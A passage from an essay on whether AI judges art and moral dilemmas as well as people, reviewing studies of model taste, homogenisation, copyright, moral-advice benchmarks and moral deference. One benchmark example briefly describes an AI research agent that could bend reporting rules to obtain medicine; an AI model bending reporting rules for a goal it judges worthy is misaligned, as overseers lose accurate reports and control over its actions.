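Even a perfect forecast of what people will like depends on whose taste it predicts. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, argues that taste has no single "ground truth", the machine-learning term for reference data that developers treat as correct. One viewer finds a photograph of a sunset beautiful and another finds it kitsch, partly because people use taste to set themselves apart from other social groups. He mentions a Google image-scoring system that learned from more than 255,000 pictures rated by amateur photographers. Its scores may predict what amateur photographers like, but a gallery that used the scores would adopt those photographers' taste.

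Averaging over more people doesn't solve the problem. Arielli expects a system built on average preferences to produce "artificial kitsch", pleasant at first and soon dull, because interesting art often violates what most people expect. Modelling each person separately instead would suit Hume's three readers, but Arielli worries that people would then see only what they already like and lose a common culture. A festival that made 50,000 personal posters might please more visitors than one poster could, but the townspeople would have no shared poster to argue about.

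No forecast can settle which of these designs to use, or whether a picture that a few people love is better than one that nobody minds.

*Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman, 2023) raises a different problem, with the people who judge AI's work. Museums and art history have taught people to read a painting both as evidence of the circumstances that produced it and as an expression of something permanent in human beings. People now read AI output in both ways. In the paper's example, Douglas Hofstadter objected to a text in which ChatGPT, writing as him, explained why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He said it got his reasons wrong and lacked the authenticity of human speech.

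Only the first complaint can be checked against Hofstadter's life, and mixing it with the second makes it impossible to settle why a work is as it is. A viewer can always attribute a feature of a poster to the training data or to some universal human quality that the data happened to contain. Hullman and colleagues also notice that critics tend to define the human element as whatever the machine's work is missing, so the definition changes whenever the machine improves. This is a reason to distrust confident verdicts that a picture "has no soul" and, equally, that it touches something deep. Hullman and colleagues expect standards of judgement to change with the technology, as they have before in art. If so, a model of today's taste will go out of date, partly because of what such models produce.

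### Will styles converge?

If millions of people take advice from a few similar models, and artists adapt to what those models recommend, art may become more uniform even if each piece of advice is good. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of beauty, but it holds only if the models recommend similar things and people follow their advice.

*Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the first condition on Korean pop music, using 373 songs and 278 official music videos by 14 girl groups. Six versions of audio models compared pairs of songs, and 28 versions of vision-language models compared pairs of videos without sound. Both items in a pair always came from the same girl group. The models compared each pair five times in each order to reduce the effects of position and chance.

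The models agreed much more about videos than about songs. Wang and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's W, which comes out higher by chance when there are few judges, so the figures here are converted to the average correlation between two models' rankings. For the songs, this average ranged from about −0.04 to 0.31 depending on the group, and for the videos from about 0.45 to 0.76. One audio model ranked aespa's "Hold On Tight" second among the group's songs, while two others ranked it last.

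For three groups, Wang and colleagues also compared the models' joint ranking of the videos with YouTube views about a week after release. The correlations were 0.66 for aespa, 0.41 for TWICE and 0.36 for IVE, but only aespa's was clearly above chance after correction for multiple tests. The models' preferences therefore have some connection with popularity, but they don't predict it nearly well enough to guide a record company's decisions.

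It is hard to say how worrying the agreement is, because no human critics ranked the same videos, so nobody knows whether the models agree with each other more than people do. The 28 versions came from only five families of models, and many were different sizes or settings of one model. The instructions also excluded originality, one of the things critics argue about most. The models therefore agreed mostly about polish in camerawork, styling, choreography and editing. Wang and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on such rankings could reinforce what is already popular and reduce variety.

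Writing offers more direct evidence of sameness. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that users had made to chatbots. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers called time either a river or a weaver. They also had 25 people rate each of a set of answers, and found that AI judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed. Some of that disagreement may be the blameless kind Hume described, where no standard can decide who is right, though he would have attributed the rest to prejudice or lack of practice.

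In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better on average, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were more similar to one another.

Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found instead that heavy exposure to AI ideas made a collection of ideas more varied, but didn't make individual ideas more creative. In their experiment, more than 800 people suggested new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from ChatGPT or from earlier participants, and their suggestions became examples for later ones. The two experiments used very different tasks, and neither followed an art form over years. Together they suggest that narrowing is a real risk that depends on how people use the models, and that giving every writer one idea reduces variety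 more than showing them a long list of examples.

### What copyright law protects

United States copyright law already treats people and machines differently as authors. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture with his AI system as its only author, and the Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which left that ruling in place.

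The court did not decide how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors, at least with the systems then available. People can still claim what they add themselves, such as their own drawing where it remains visible in the output, later changes, or a creative arrangement of several images. Under this approach the Office refused to register the whole of a picture that Jason Allen had made with the image generator Midjourney. Arielli recounts that the same picture had won first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, where the jury judged it by taste rather than by the legal test of authorship. Allen took the Office to court over the refusal.

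The rule gives companies a commercial reason to involve people, because competitors can generally copy a purely machine-made poster. But it doesn't ban such posters, require labels on them, or stop a model from imitating an artist's general style. It also doesn't determine who should choose. In the Copyright Office's view, a director who picked the best of forty AI drafts would not become the author of that draft, however good her taste.

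### A human final say, or several judges?

The case for giving a human the final say is strongest for the choice of goal. Whoever decides whom a poster should please, and for how long, is choosing on behalf of the town, and the town can hold a director or a board to account for that choice. There is a similar case where a decision claims to express a person's own response, as with a jury's prize, a signed review or an artist's choice of what to leave in a painting. Kant, Wollheim and Nguyen help to explain why a forecast can't replace that response, but their arguments apply to everyone who looks at the poster and don't show that the director in particular must choose it.

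Hume gives people a different role. If a machine predicted his judges faithfully, the judges would not need to make every choice themselves, but they would have to keep judging independently. Otherwise nobody could tell when the machine was wrong, and it would have only old verdicts to learn from.

The danger that taste will narrow is a reason to vary how work is chosen, but not a reason to prefer human judges. One human curator who chose the posters for every festival in the country would narrow taste as surely as one model would. Festivals could avoid that by using different juries, using models trained on different people's taste, or reserving a few places for work that the usual judge rejected.

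## Is AI worse than people at moral judgement?

Suppose the festival director finds out that a volunteer took £200 from the ticket desk to buy medicine for his father. She asks a friend and an AI system whether to report him, and they disagree. As with the posters, no later event will show which was right.

Researchers therefore ask readers which advice they prefer, or check whether the advice mentions what moral philosophers would consider. They reword the question to see whether the verdict changes. They can also hide the theft in a long account of the weekend to see whether the adviser notices that it matters. An adviser can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

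Many older tests measured how closely a model's verdicts matched most people's. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a program that predicted everyone's arithmetic mistakes would not be good at arithmetic. Models didn't match people's verdicts very closely anyway. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings given by 940 people. The newer model was GPT-4o, from 2024. The models' ratings rose and fell with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts higher and bad acts lower than people did.

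### Advice that readers prefer

An early blind test used very easy cases. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked GPT-4 and 68 undergraduates why ten acts were or were not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers kept the students' best answer and GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults, who didn't know a machine was involved, compared the two.

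The raters judged GPT-4's answers to be more virtuous, intelligent, fair and trustworthy than the student answers, but no more compassionate. The effect size was large (r = −0.64, where the minus sign means a preference for the computer), but it reflects the consistency of the raters' preference more than its strength. Across ten pairs, the median rater chose GPT-4's answer only 1.4 more times than the student's, averaged over the qualities. Most people already know that armed robbery is wrong, so the experiment mainly tested who explained it better. GPT-4's answers were also longer, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to style.

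Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) tested harder cases, using 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. They had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and about equally nuanced. The advantage was slight, according to the study's own summary, quoted in Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu's *Crocodile Tears*. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 501 people slightly preferred explanations from an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to those of ordinary people.

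Those raters had no special training. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 100 raters recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy. They chose 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have learned his answers, and gave it one of his replies as a guide to style.

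In direct comparisons, participants chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57 percent of the time. The figure was about 60 percent for the online group, 56 percent for the experts and 51 percent for the students. Only the online group's preference was clearly more than chance. Just eleven experts made these comparisons, so their result is compatible with a marked preference for either adviser. In a separate test, participants rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from 1 to 7. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah, which could be chance, but the data rule out more than a small advantage for him.

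As with fiction, people's choices changed when they knew who the author was. In a later experiment, the researchers divided 642 lay people into three groups. The first group read both pieces of advice without knowing who wrote them, and chose GPT-4's as more useful in 54 percent of cases. The second group knew who wrote each piece, and chose GPT-4's in 47 percent. The third group saw only the dilemmas, and wanted advice from an AI in 27 percent. The wording may explain some of that last difference, because the researchers asked the third group whose advice they would prefer and the other two which advice was more useful.

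The fact that people prefer a piece of advice is weak evidence that it is right. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that casual online raters are more reliable than Appiah, who thought about each case at length. Terwiesch, one of the researchers who ran the comparison with experts, adds that a persuasive adviser can convince people that its advice is good. GPT-4o also used more positive and more moral language than Appiah, which may have raised its ratings.

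Ratings are also less useful for judging advice than for judging a poster. If most of the town likes a poster, that is evidence that it is likeable, but most of the director's colleagues may like the advice to say nothing about the £200 because it saves them an awkward conversation. Still, the ratings are evidence against the view that AI advice is plainly bad. If it were, the academics and clergy should have rejected it, as the trained readers rejected fiction from prompted models.

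### When nobody points out what matters

When a newspaper column describes a moral dilemma, someone has already decided which facts to mention. Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this selection helps AI models make moral judgements. They tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The first used twelve short cases from published collections. The six models and 22 lay people had to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information they would want. The researchers used each model's first answer but the best of several human answers, so the models were up against better answers than an average person would give. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs.

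For the second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new cases from an unpublished collection of stories. They removed words that signal a moral issue and left the important facts among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional moral philosophers, again choosing the best for each case, and recruited 586 new raters.

| Skill | Published cases: models that differed clearly from lay people | New cases: models that differed clearly from lay people |
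|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant features | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Saying why they matter | 1 better | none |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | 1 better | none |
| Spotting missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

On the published cases, no model did clearly worse than the lay people at any task. On the new ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the lay people at finding relevant features, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did roughly as well. The margins were modest in both directions. For this task, the paper's estimates imply that raters would choose GPT-4o's answer over the lay person's about 58 percent of the time on the published cases, and Claude's about 41 percent of the time on the new ones.

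The reversal suggests that the models had relied on somebody else to select the facts. It doesn't prove this, because the new cases were unfamiliar as well as cluttered. The models may have been trained on the published cases or discussions of them.

Raters judged the philosophers' answers no better than the lay people's on any of the five skills. Either a career in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or ordinary raters can't recognise when it does. If the raters can't, their verdicts on the models are doubtful too, including the verdict that some models missed what mattered.

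Video offers a different test of noticing, because nobody has described the scene in words. In EgoNormia, a 2025 test, models had to judge what social norms required in situations filmed from a participant's point of view. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that the best vision-language models still did far worse than people. All six models that Kilov and colleagues tested were old by the time the final version of their paper was published in July 2026. Both results need repeating on current systems.

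### Scoring answers against philosophers' lists

Researchers can also avoid relying on raters' impressions by deciding in advance what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench*, by Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), does this for 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappetising meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

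For each dilemma, one of 53 people trained in moral philosophy wrote a *rubric*, a list of at least 20 criteria for judging an answer. A second expert reviewed it. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. For the theft at the festival, a rubric might give +2 for considering what would happen to the father and −3 for suggesting that the director threaten the volunteer. An AI judge checks each answer against every criterion. An answer that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones gets full marks.

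Chiu and colleagues mainly scored the models' *thinking traces*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Across 14 models, the traces met an average of 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48 percent of those about logic, such as explaining how one consideration outweighs another. (These averages come from the paper's figures for each model. Its text gives lower averages.) The scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics or coding, and smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company.

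These scores may depend more on what the traces include than on how well the models reason. Companies with closed models usually release only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a shorter text is likely to meet fewer criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces met only 27 percent of the logic criteria, but when Zhu and Lazar scored the final answers of 13 models against the same rubrics, it came first with 75 out of 100.

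The 13 models' final answers scored between 63 and 75 out of 100. Chiu and colleagues also had experts write careful analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. One set scored 0.53 on average, and a second set, arguing for the opposite conclusions, scored 0.55. The paper describes its scale in two ways, which would put the experts at either about 54 or about 77 out of 100. The models did better than the experts if the first figure is right, and came close if the second is. The comparison is rough, because it covers few cases and longer answers tend to score higher, but it gives no sign that the models were far behind.

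### Giving models the philosophers' task

Zhu and Lazar argue that the test gave people and models different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might mention, whereas each model wrote a single answer, and a sensible answer doesn't mention everything. Lazar also worked on the buried-facts experiments, so he had not always rated the models highly. He and Zhu asked seven models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, then had the same AI judge check how many of the philosophers' points each rubric contained.

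| Model | Score for its rubric | Score for its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 58% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81% | 54% |

The three frontier models at the top covered 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had listed, so their ordinary answers had left out points they could produce when asked. But the four small models at the bottom did nearly as well, and two of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, came close to GPT-5.4, so the test doesn't measure much of what separates a good moral adviser from a poor one. Listing considerations may be easy. The AI judge may also give too much credit to broad criteria that would suit almost any dilemma. Researchers could check this by scoring each rubric against a different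 dilemma.

Each dilemma also has only one expert rubric, so there is no measure of how closely experts agree. A second philosopher might have covered 89 percent of the rubric or only 60 percent.

Zhu and Lazar next counted the points that only one side had made. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, 5,748 points appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 only in the philosopher's. Most of the difference came from points about how to reason well, such as framing the dilemma fairly, separating facts from assumptions or admitting uncertainty. In the three categories most plainly about morality (consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles), the totals were nearly equal, with 1,448 points made only by the models and 1,330 only by the philosophers.

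The wording of the rubrics also explains some of the models' low scores. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs of rubric items, one written by a philosopher and one by a model, that made the same or nearly the same point, and scored the same answers against both. The answers met the model's version 89.4 percent of the time and the philosopher's 81.4 percent. Philosophers often added a condition, for example that a solution be both "suitable and humane", so an answer could make the main point and still fail.

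Under *MoReBench*'s instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria broke this rule. It suggested new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro checked. With the rewritten criteria, the 13 models' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The 18.4-point rise in the reanalysis shows that the original scores didn't prove bad moral reasoning, but it gives much less support to the claim that the models reason well. Making a criterion more general usually makes it easier to meet, and here AI models rewrote a test that AI models then took. On the rewritten test, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4. Nearly every model now passes, as with the easiest pairs in the design tests.

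It also doesn't test whether a model's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists, which is what the director needs most. A model could list the father's illness, the volunteer's honesty, the other volunteers' trust and the festival's duty to its donors, then recommend something that ignores half of them. Zhu and Lazar accept that checking this would need a different kind of test. They also limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas, in which somebody has already stated the problem.

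### The same question in different words

If the director asks "Should I report him?" and the AI says no, it should say yes to "Should I keep quiet?", assuming those are her only choices. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues in which models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when both questions posed the same choice. The models also favoured doing nothing over acting. People in the study had no leaning towards "no" and a weaker preference for doing nothing. PsyPost quotes Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, warning that advice can seem compelling without being sound.

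This is some of the best evidence that people judge better in at least one respect, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of the right answer. If the AI tells the director not to report the theft and also tells her not to keep quiet about it, it can't be right both times, whatever she should do.

Emotional details that are irrelevant to the moral question can also change a model's judgement. Shaw and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Zhu and Lazar, found that adding such details shifted models' judgements by more than 30 percent, even in cases with little ambiguity. This is a serious fault in an adviser, but the figure alone doesn't show that people are more consistent, since irrelevant emotions can sway them too.

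A model can be perfectly consistent and still judge badly, as it would if it blamed everyone. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey from the Australian National University group behind the experiments with buried facts, describes a test on more than 10,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79 percent of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 87 percent. GPT-4 and Claude gave much the same verdicts when asked again, but the models often disagreed with one another. The combined verdict of all the models came close to the human consensus, which suggests that some of their individual biases cancelled out. These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would judge the same quarrels.

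### Too sure in tragic choices?

A wise adviser might be expected to hesitate over a dilemma with no good option. In April 2025, Hubbard and colleagues at Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation tested whether AI models do so, running GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15 times each. A "taboo" trade-off set a value that many people hold sacred, such as workers' safety, against one that is not, such as profit. A "routine" trade-off involved no sacred values, as in a choice between higher pay and a shorter commute. A "tragic" trade-off set two sacred values against each other. For example, a chief executive could afford to make a factory safer or to reduce its pollution, but not both.

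The models rated the tragic choices about as difficult as the routine ones, and much harder than the taboo ones. Yet in 52 of the 60 tragic choices they favoured the option that dealt with an immediate threat to human safety, whereas people in earlier research had split roughly evenly. Hubbard and colleagues compare the models' professed difficulty to crocodile tears and say it would be a sign of duplicity in a person.

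That accusation goes further than the evidence. Someone can find a choice painful and still always put immediate danger first. Running one model 15 times is also more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people, so the 60 runs are not equivalent to 60 people's answers. The order of the options may also explain some of the models' agreement. The safety option came first in the tragic choices, and in the routine ones, where neither option should have had a moral advantage, the models chose the first option 26 times and the second three times.

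The models' answers to the tragic choices weren't especially firm either. On a sliding scale where lower numbers meant a firmer preference for the first option, they averaged 2.65, compared with 1.48 for taboo choices and 3.45 for routine ones. The models leaned towards the same option in the tragic cases, but not to the extreme. Their uniformity is still a concern, as it was with taste, because most users may get the same answer to choices that divide thoughtful people.

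### Performance and competence

Two 2026 papers, one by Julia Haas and colleagues in *Nature* and one by Snoswell and colleagues, raise a more general objection, which Zhu and Lazar also report. Acceptable answers show *moral performance* but don't by themselves show *moral competence*, which requires the model to reach those answers by recognising and weighing what matters morally.

The difference has practical consequences. Two advisers might both tell the director to speak to the volunteer before doing anything else. One has thought about the sick father, the size of the theft and the chance of an innocent explanation. The other has read thousands of advice columns and noticed that "talk to him first" is usually a popular answer. Their advice will be the same until they face a case where talking first is a mistake, perhaps because the volunteer has threatened a colleague who saw him take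 the money.

Researchers can't distinguish these advisers by their good scores on familiar dilemmas, but they can by changing the details of a case. They can add the threat to see whether the advice changes, or instead add something irrelevant, such as the weather, to see whether the advice stays the same. The experiments with buried facts, reworded questions and emotional distractions all work this way, and models did worse on them than on tidy dilemmas. These results are evidence for the objection, at least for the models that researchers tested.

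People should meet the same standard. A columnist can also recommend a conversation out of habit, and most people have at some time reached a moral verdict before finding reasons for it. Nobody checked how the philosophers and lay people in these studies reached their answers.

A stronger version of the objection is that a machine can't understand morality, however good its answers are, because it has never suffered or cared about anyone. Weizenbaum thought something similar. No test of the machine's answers can refute this objection, so the objection can't support a prediction that those answers will be worse than a person's. It may still give people a reason not to take moral verdicts from a machine, however well the machine judges.

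### The competence claim in late 2026

The evidence no longer supports the claim that people judge better than AI when giving written advice on a dilemma that someone has already described. Lay readers, business students and a few experts judged a 2023 model's advice to be as good as a distinguished columnist's. Models available in early 2026 could identify most of what a philosopher would consider. Neither result shows that the AI's advice was correct, but those who claim that people give better advice also have difficulty showing that human advice is correct.

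The claim is better supported for two skills, judging a case consistently when it is reworded and noticing what matters in a mass of detail. Studies of both compared models directly with people and found some models worse. But those models date from 2025 or earlier, and by late 2026 AI systems handle long, untidy tasks far better. That progress may or may not carry over to moral questions. *MoReBench* found no link between moral reasoning and skill at mathematics or code, but its scores depended so much on how models displayed their working that it could have missed a real link.

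Nearly all these tests also begin with a written description, but before the director could write one, she had to notice that the cash was short, wonder why the volunteer had seemed upset all week, and find out about his father. Her choice of which facts to include then limits how good the AI's advice can be.

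## If an AI gave better moral advice, should people follow it?

The festival director can decide about the £200 this week and change her mind the next, but some moral decisions can't be reversed. Suppose an 81-year-old woman has had a severe stroke and is on a ventilator. She can't communicate and left no written instructions, so her doctors ask her son and daughter whether she would want treatment to continue. The son thinks she would, but the daughter disagrees. Suppose also that an AI system on their phones judges such questions better than either of them.

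*Moral deference* means adopting a moral verdict because someone or something else, such as an AI, gave it, without understanding the reasons for it. The dispute about it resembles the one about relying on other people's taste, except that adopting a moral verdict can help or harm others, while someone who adopts an opinion of a painting mainly misses out on looking at it.

### What a borrowed verdict lacks

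The philosopher Sarah McGrath pointed out that deferring to someone else on moral questions seems odd in a way that deferring on other questions doesn't. People take a stranger's word for the time of a train, but it would be odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a stranger said so.

Alison Hills's explanation for why borrowing a moral verdict seems odd is that the borrower doesn't understand it. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) applies her argument to AI advisers. Someone can memorise every fact about the fall of Constantinople and still not understand why the city fell. Similarly, someone can learn on good authority that stealing from a friend is wrong without understanding why, and then not know how to judge a slightly different case. Such a person also can't justify the verdict to others. The son could tell his sister only that the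 system had recommended it, which gives her no reasons to examine.

Howell and Crisp object instead that virtue needs practice, so people who adopt others' moral verdicts never develop it. Fileva argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, because a community finds its mistakes when its members think for themselves. Her argument is stronger when the adviser is an AI. People in the next parish may notice a priest's bad advice, but if millions of people follow one model, they will all make the same mistake, with fewer people left to notice it.

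Paulina Sliwa replies that people rightly take moral advice all the time. They ask a friend because they are angry or have something to gain and don't trust their own judgement, and nobody thinks worse of them for it.

Sliwa's reply is convincing for single decisions. If the son suspects that guilt about living abroad is making him want treatment at any cost, he is right to trust someone steadier, even if he can't follow all of their reasoning. His moral development matters, but his mother shouldn't have to die a worse death for the sake of it. The objections are stronger against habitual deference. Landes and colleagues warn of "deskilling", in which people lose an ability because they let a device do the task for them. They cite evidence that this happens to drivers' sense of direction, but for moral skill they present it only as a risk.

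### An adviser that starts from the user's own values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software that would tell people what to do based on their own principles. They took the idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who imagined an "ideal observer" who knew all the non-moral facts, had no personal stake, felt no passions and was perfectly consistent. The software would approximate these qualities but let users choose the values.

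Most of their examples involve small decisions. A shopper cares about animals but has no time to find out which eggs are really free-range, so the software checks for her. If she has no worked-out moral theory, it asks her about different situations and infers her rules from her answers. A Catholic could choose a version that Catholic experts had set up. The software could also rank options by how well each fits the user's standards.

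Hills's objection hardly applies to the egg case, because the shopper already understands why she cares about hens and defers only about how farms keep them. The stroke case is harder. The son and daughter both value their mother's life and want to spare her suffering, so they need to work out which matters more here. If they took the top option in a ranking, they would be deferring on that moral question.

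Giubilini and Savulescu would also have moral experts build some limits into the AI, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill. People disagree about whether switching off a ventilator is killing or letting die, so the experts would have to settle part of the family's question in advance.

Giubilini and Savulescu defend the proposal by saying that people already rely on others whose moral judgement they admire, and that surprising advice would make users think. For example, a utilitarian advised to give half her income to charity might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding.

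Landes and colleagues doubt that users would think so hard. People tend to believe that their own values are better than other people's, so they will readily trust a machine that works from those values. They may also feel that they finished their moral work when they set it up. If the machine broke down, they would be no better at judging moral questions than before.

Landes and colleagues prefer an "inspiration machine" to an "authority machine". An inspiration machine is like someone who, instead of telling a friend that it is raining, points to the window so she can see for herself. It might ask a diner why she would choose the vegan pizza over the steak, or mention that her answer follows a known moral principle. It could even state a view, provided she treated it as something to think about. The two proposals are closer than these labels suggest, since Giubilini and Savulescu also wanted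 their adviser to ask questions and prompt reflection, but they hoped it might eventually persuade people too.

### Robbins's case against machines that evaluate

The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks that nobody should ask a machine for a moral verdict at all. *What machines shouldn't do* argues that people have tried to keep control over machines' decisions without first asking which decisions machines should make. Robbins (2022), in *What Machine's Shouldn't Do*, the summary of a talk, lays out most of the argument:

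1. People should give a machine a task only if they can, at least in principle, establish how well it performs.
2. Some outputs are descriptive, such as "this scan shows a bleed". Others are evaluative, such as "this treatment is not worth continuing", and say how the world ought to be.
3. Nobody can establish how well a machine evaluates, because there is no independent result to compare its verdicts with.
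4. So machines should produce only descriptive outputs.

Robbins gives further reasons for the same conclusion. People assess an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and he holds that current AI can't supply these. He also thinks that machines lack the moral agency needed to evaluate, and that people who let them do so would lose control over what words like "dangerous" apply to. His earlier dissertation, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), covers cases where a machine's output could lead a state to watch, detain or shoot a suspect who is not a terrorist.

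The third step is a problem for Robbins because it is just as true of people. No independent result shows how often the daughter, a judge or a hospital ethics committee is right about what ought to happen. If that disqualified a machine, it would disqualify them too. Robbins can reply that people are moral agents and machines aren't, but then the argument depends on who can answer for a verdict rather than on whether anyone can check it. That makes it a claim about authority, which no test of the machine's verdicts could refute. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that if machines can't bear responsibility, this limits when people may treat their outputs as reasons for belief.

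The third step is also too strong. A model has made a mistake if it gives contradictory answers when someone rewords the question, or if its recommendation rests on a false prognosis. Checking for these mistakes can expose a bad adviser, but it can't show that an adviser is good.

Robbins's claim about missing considerations is much less convincing now that chatbots set out reasons at length. In the tests against philosophers' lists, they covered most of what an expert would mention. Those reasons may not be what produced the verdict, but the son and daughter can weigh them without knowing how the machine arrived at them. When they do, they are judging for themselves rather than deferring. Robbins's argument is therefore much stronger against accepting a machine's verdict than against using one to find considerations.

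### How would anyone know that it had improved?

Matt Prewitt of RadicalxChange, an organisation that works on new democratic institutions, raises the same difficulty in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* (2024). Prewitt points out that asking ordinary users to grade an AI's moral judgement assumes that their own is sound, while asking supposedly wise people assumes that the right people have been chosen. Chess players can safely learn from a chess program because the rules fix who wins and the program beats them. People have no similar way to tell whether a moral adviser is making them wiser.

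Prewitt also describes how an adviser could seem to improve without changing. Suppose a model agrees with most people on 70 of 100 dilemmas. Over the next few years, people consult it often and come to accept its answer on 20 of the other 30. Its score rises to 90, although its answers have not changed.

Prewitt concludes that people can never be confident that an AI judges values better than they do. By the same reasoning, they can't be confident that it judges worse, and he accepts that human judgement is fallible. This uncertainty doesn't favour the human, but it is a reason to keep some judges who haven't consulted the AI, because otherwise people may agree with it only because it advised them. It also means that the son and daughter could have a better moral adviser on their phones and be unable to tell.

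### Who decides, and how

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas argues that even if people could tell that an AI's moral advice was better, getting the best answer isn't all that matters. He compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and may hardly care whether it comes from a doctor or a program. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge loses something even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's would be, because the robot is not a fellow citizen, has no share in human solidarity and can't answer for its decision as a human judge can.

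Tasioulas makes a similar argument about politics. Voting and debating may produce better laws, but taking part also affirms that citizens are free and equal. An expert system that wrote excellent laws would take that away. He mentions a poll in which 51 percent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. He reads this as disillusionment with democracy, but it is awkward for his argument, because many citizens seem willing to give up some of the participation he values.

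His other argument is that some choices have no single best answer. Teaching might suit someone better than surgery, but several other careers might suit them no worse than teaching. When values conflict like this, people express and form their characters by choosing, so there is good reason to leave the choice to them. If there is no single best answer, some disagreement between judges is also acceptable variation rather than error. In bail decisions, for instance, a judge has to consider how serious the charge is, who depends on the accused, and how likely the accused is to flee.

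A man who spends an extra three years in prison because his judge was prejudiced gets little comfort from the judge being human. If a human judge is a courtesy owed to the defendant, he might reasonably give it up for a fairer sentence. Tasioulas could answer that the public also has an interest in how its courts work, but the public includes the victims of the judge's mistakes. Tasioulas also accepts that results matter, and says there may be no single best balance between consistency and human discretion. His argument therefore supports human judges if they do about as well as the machine, or somewhat worse, but it doesn't establish how much worse would be too much.

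Only part of this applies to the hospital. There may well be no single right answer to how much suffering a few more months of life are worth. But the choice should express the character of the mother, who can't take part in it. Her children have a claim to decide because they know her and speak for her, and that claim weakens if they decide by what they would want for themselves.

### How easily advice changes moral views

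The philosophical dispute assumes that people choose whether to defer to AI. Three 2026 papers examine how AI influences moral views and where people say they would accept it.

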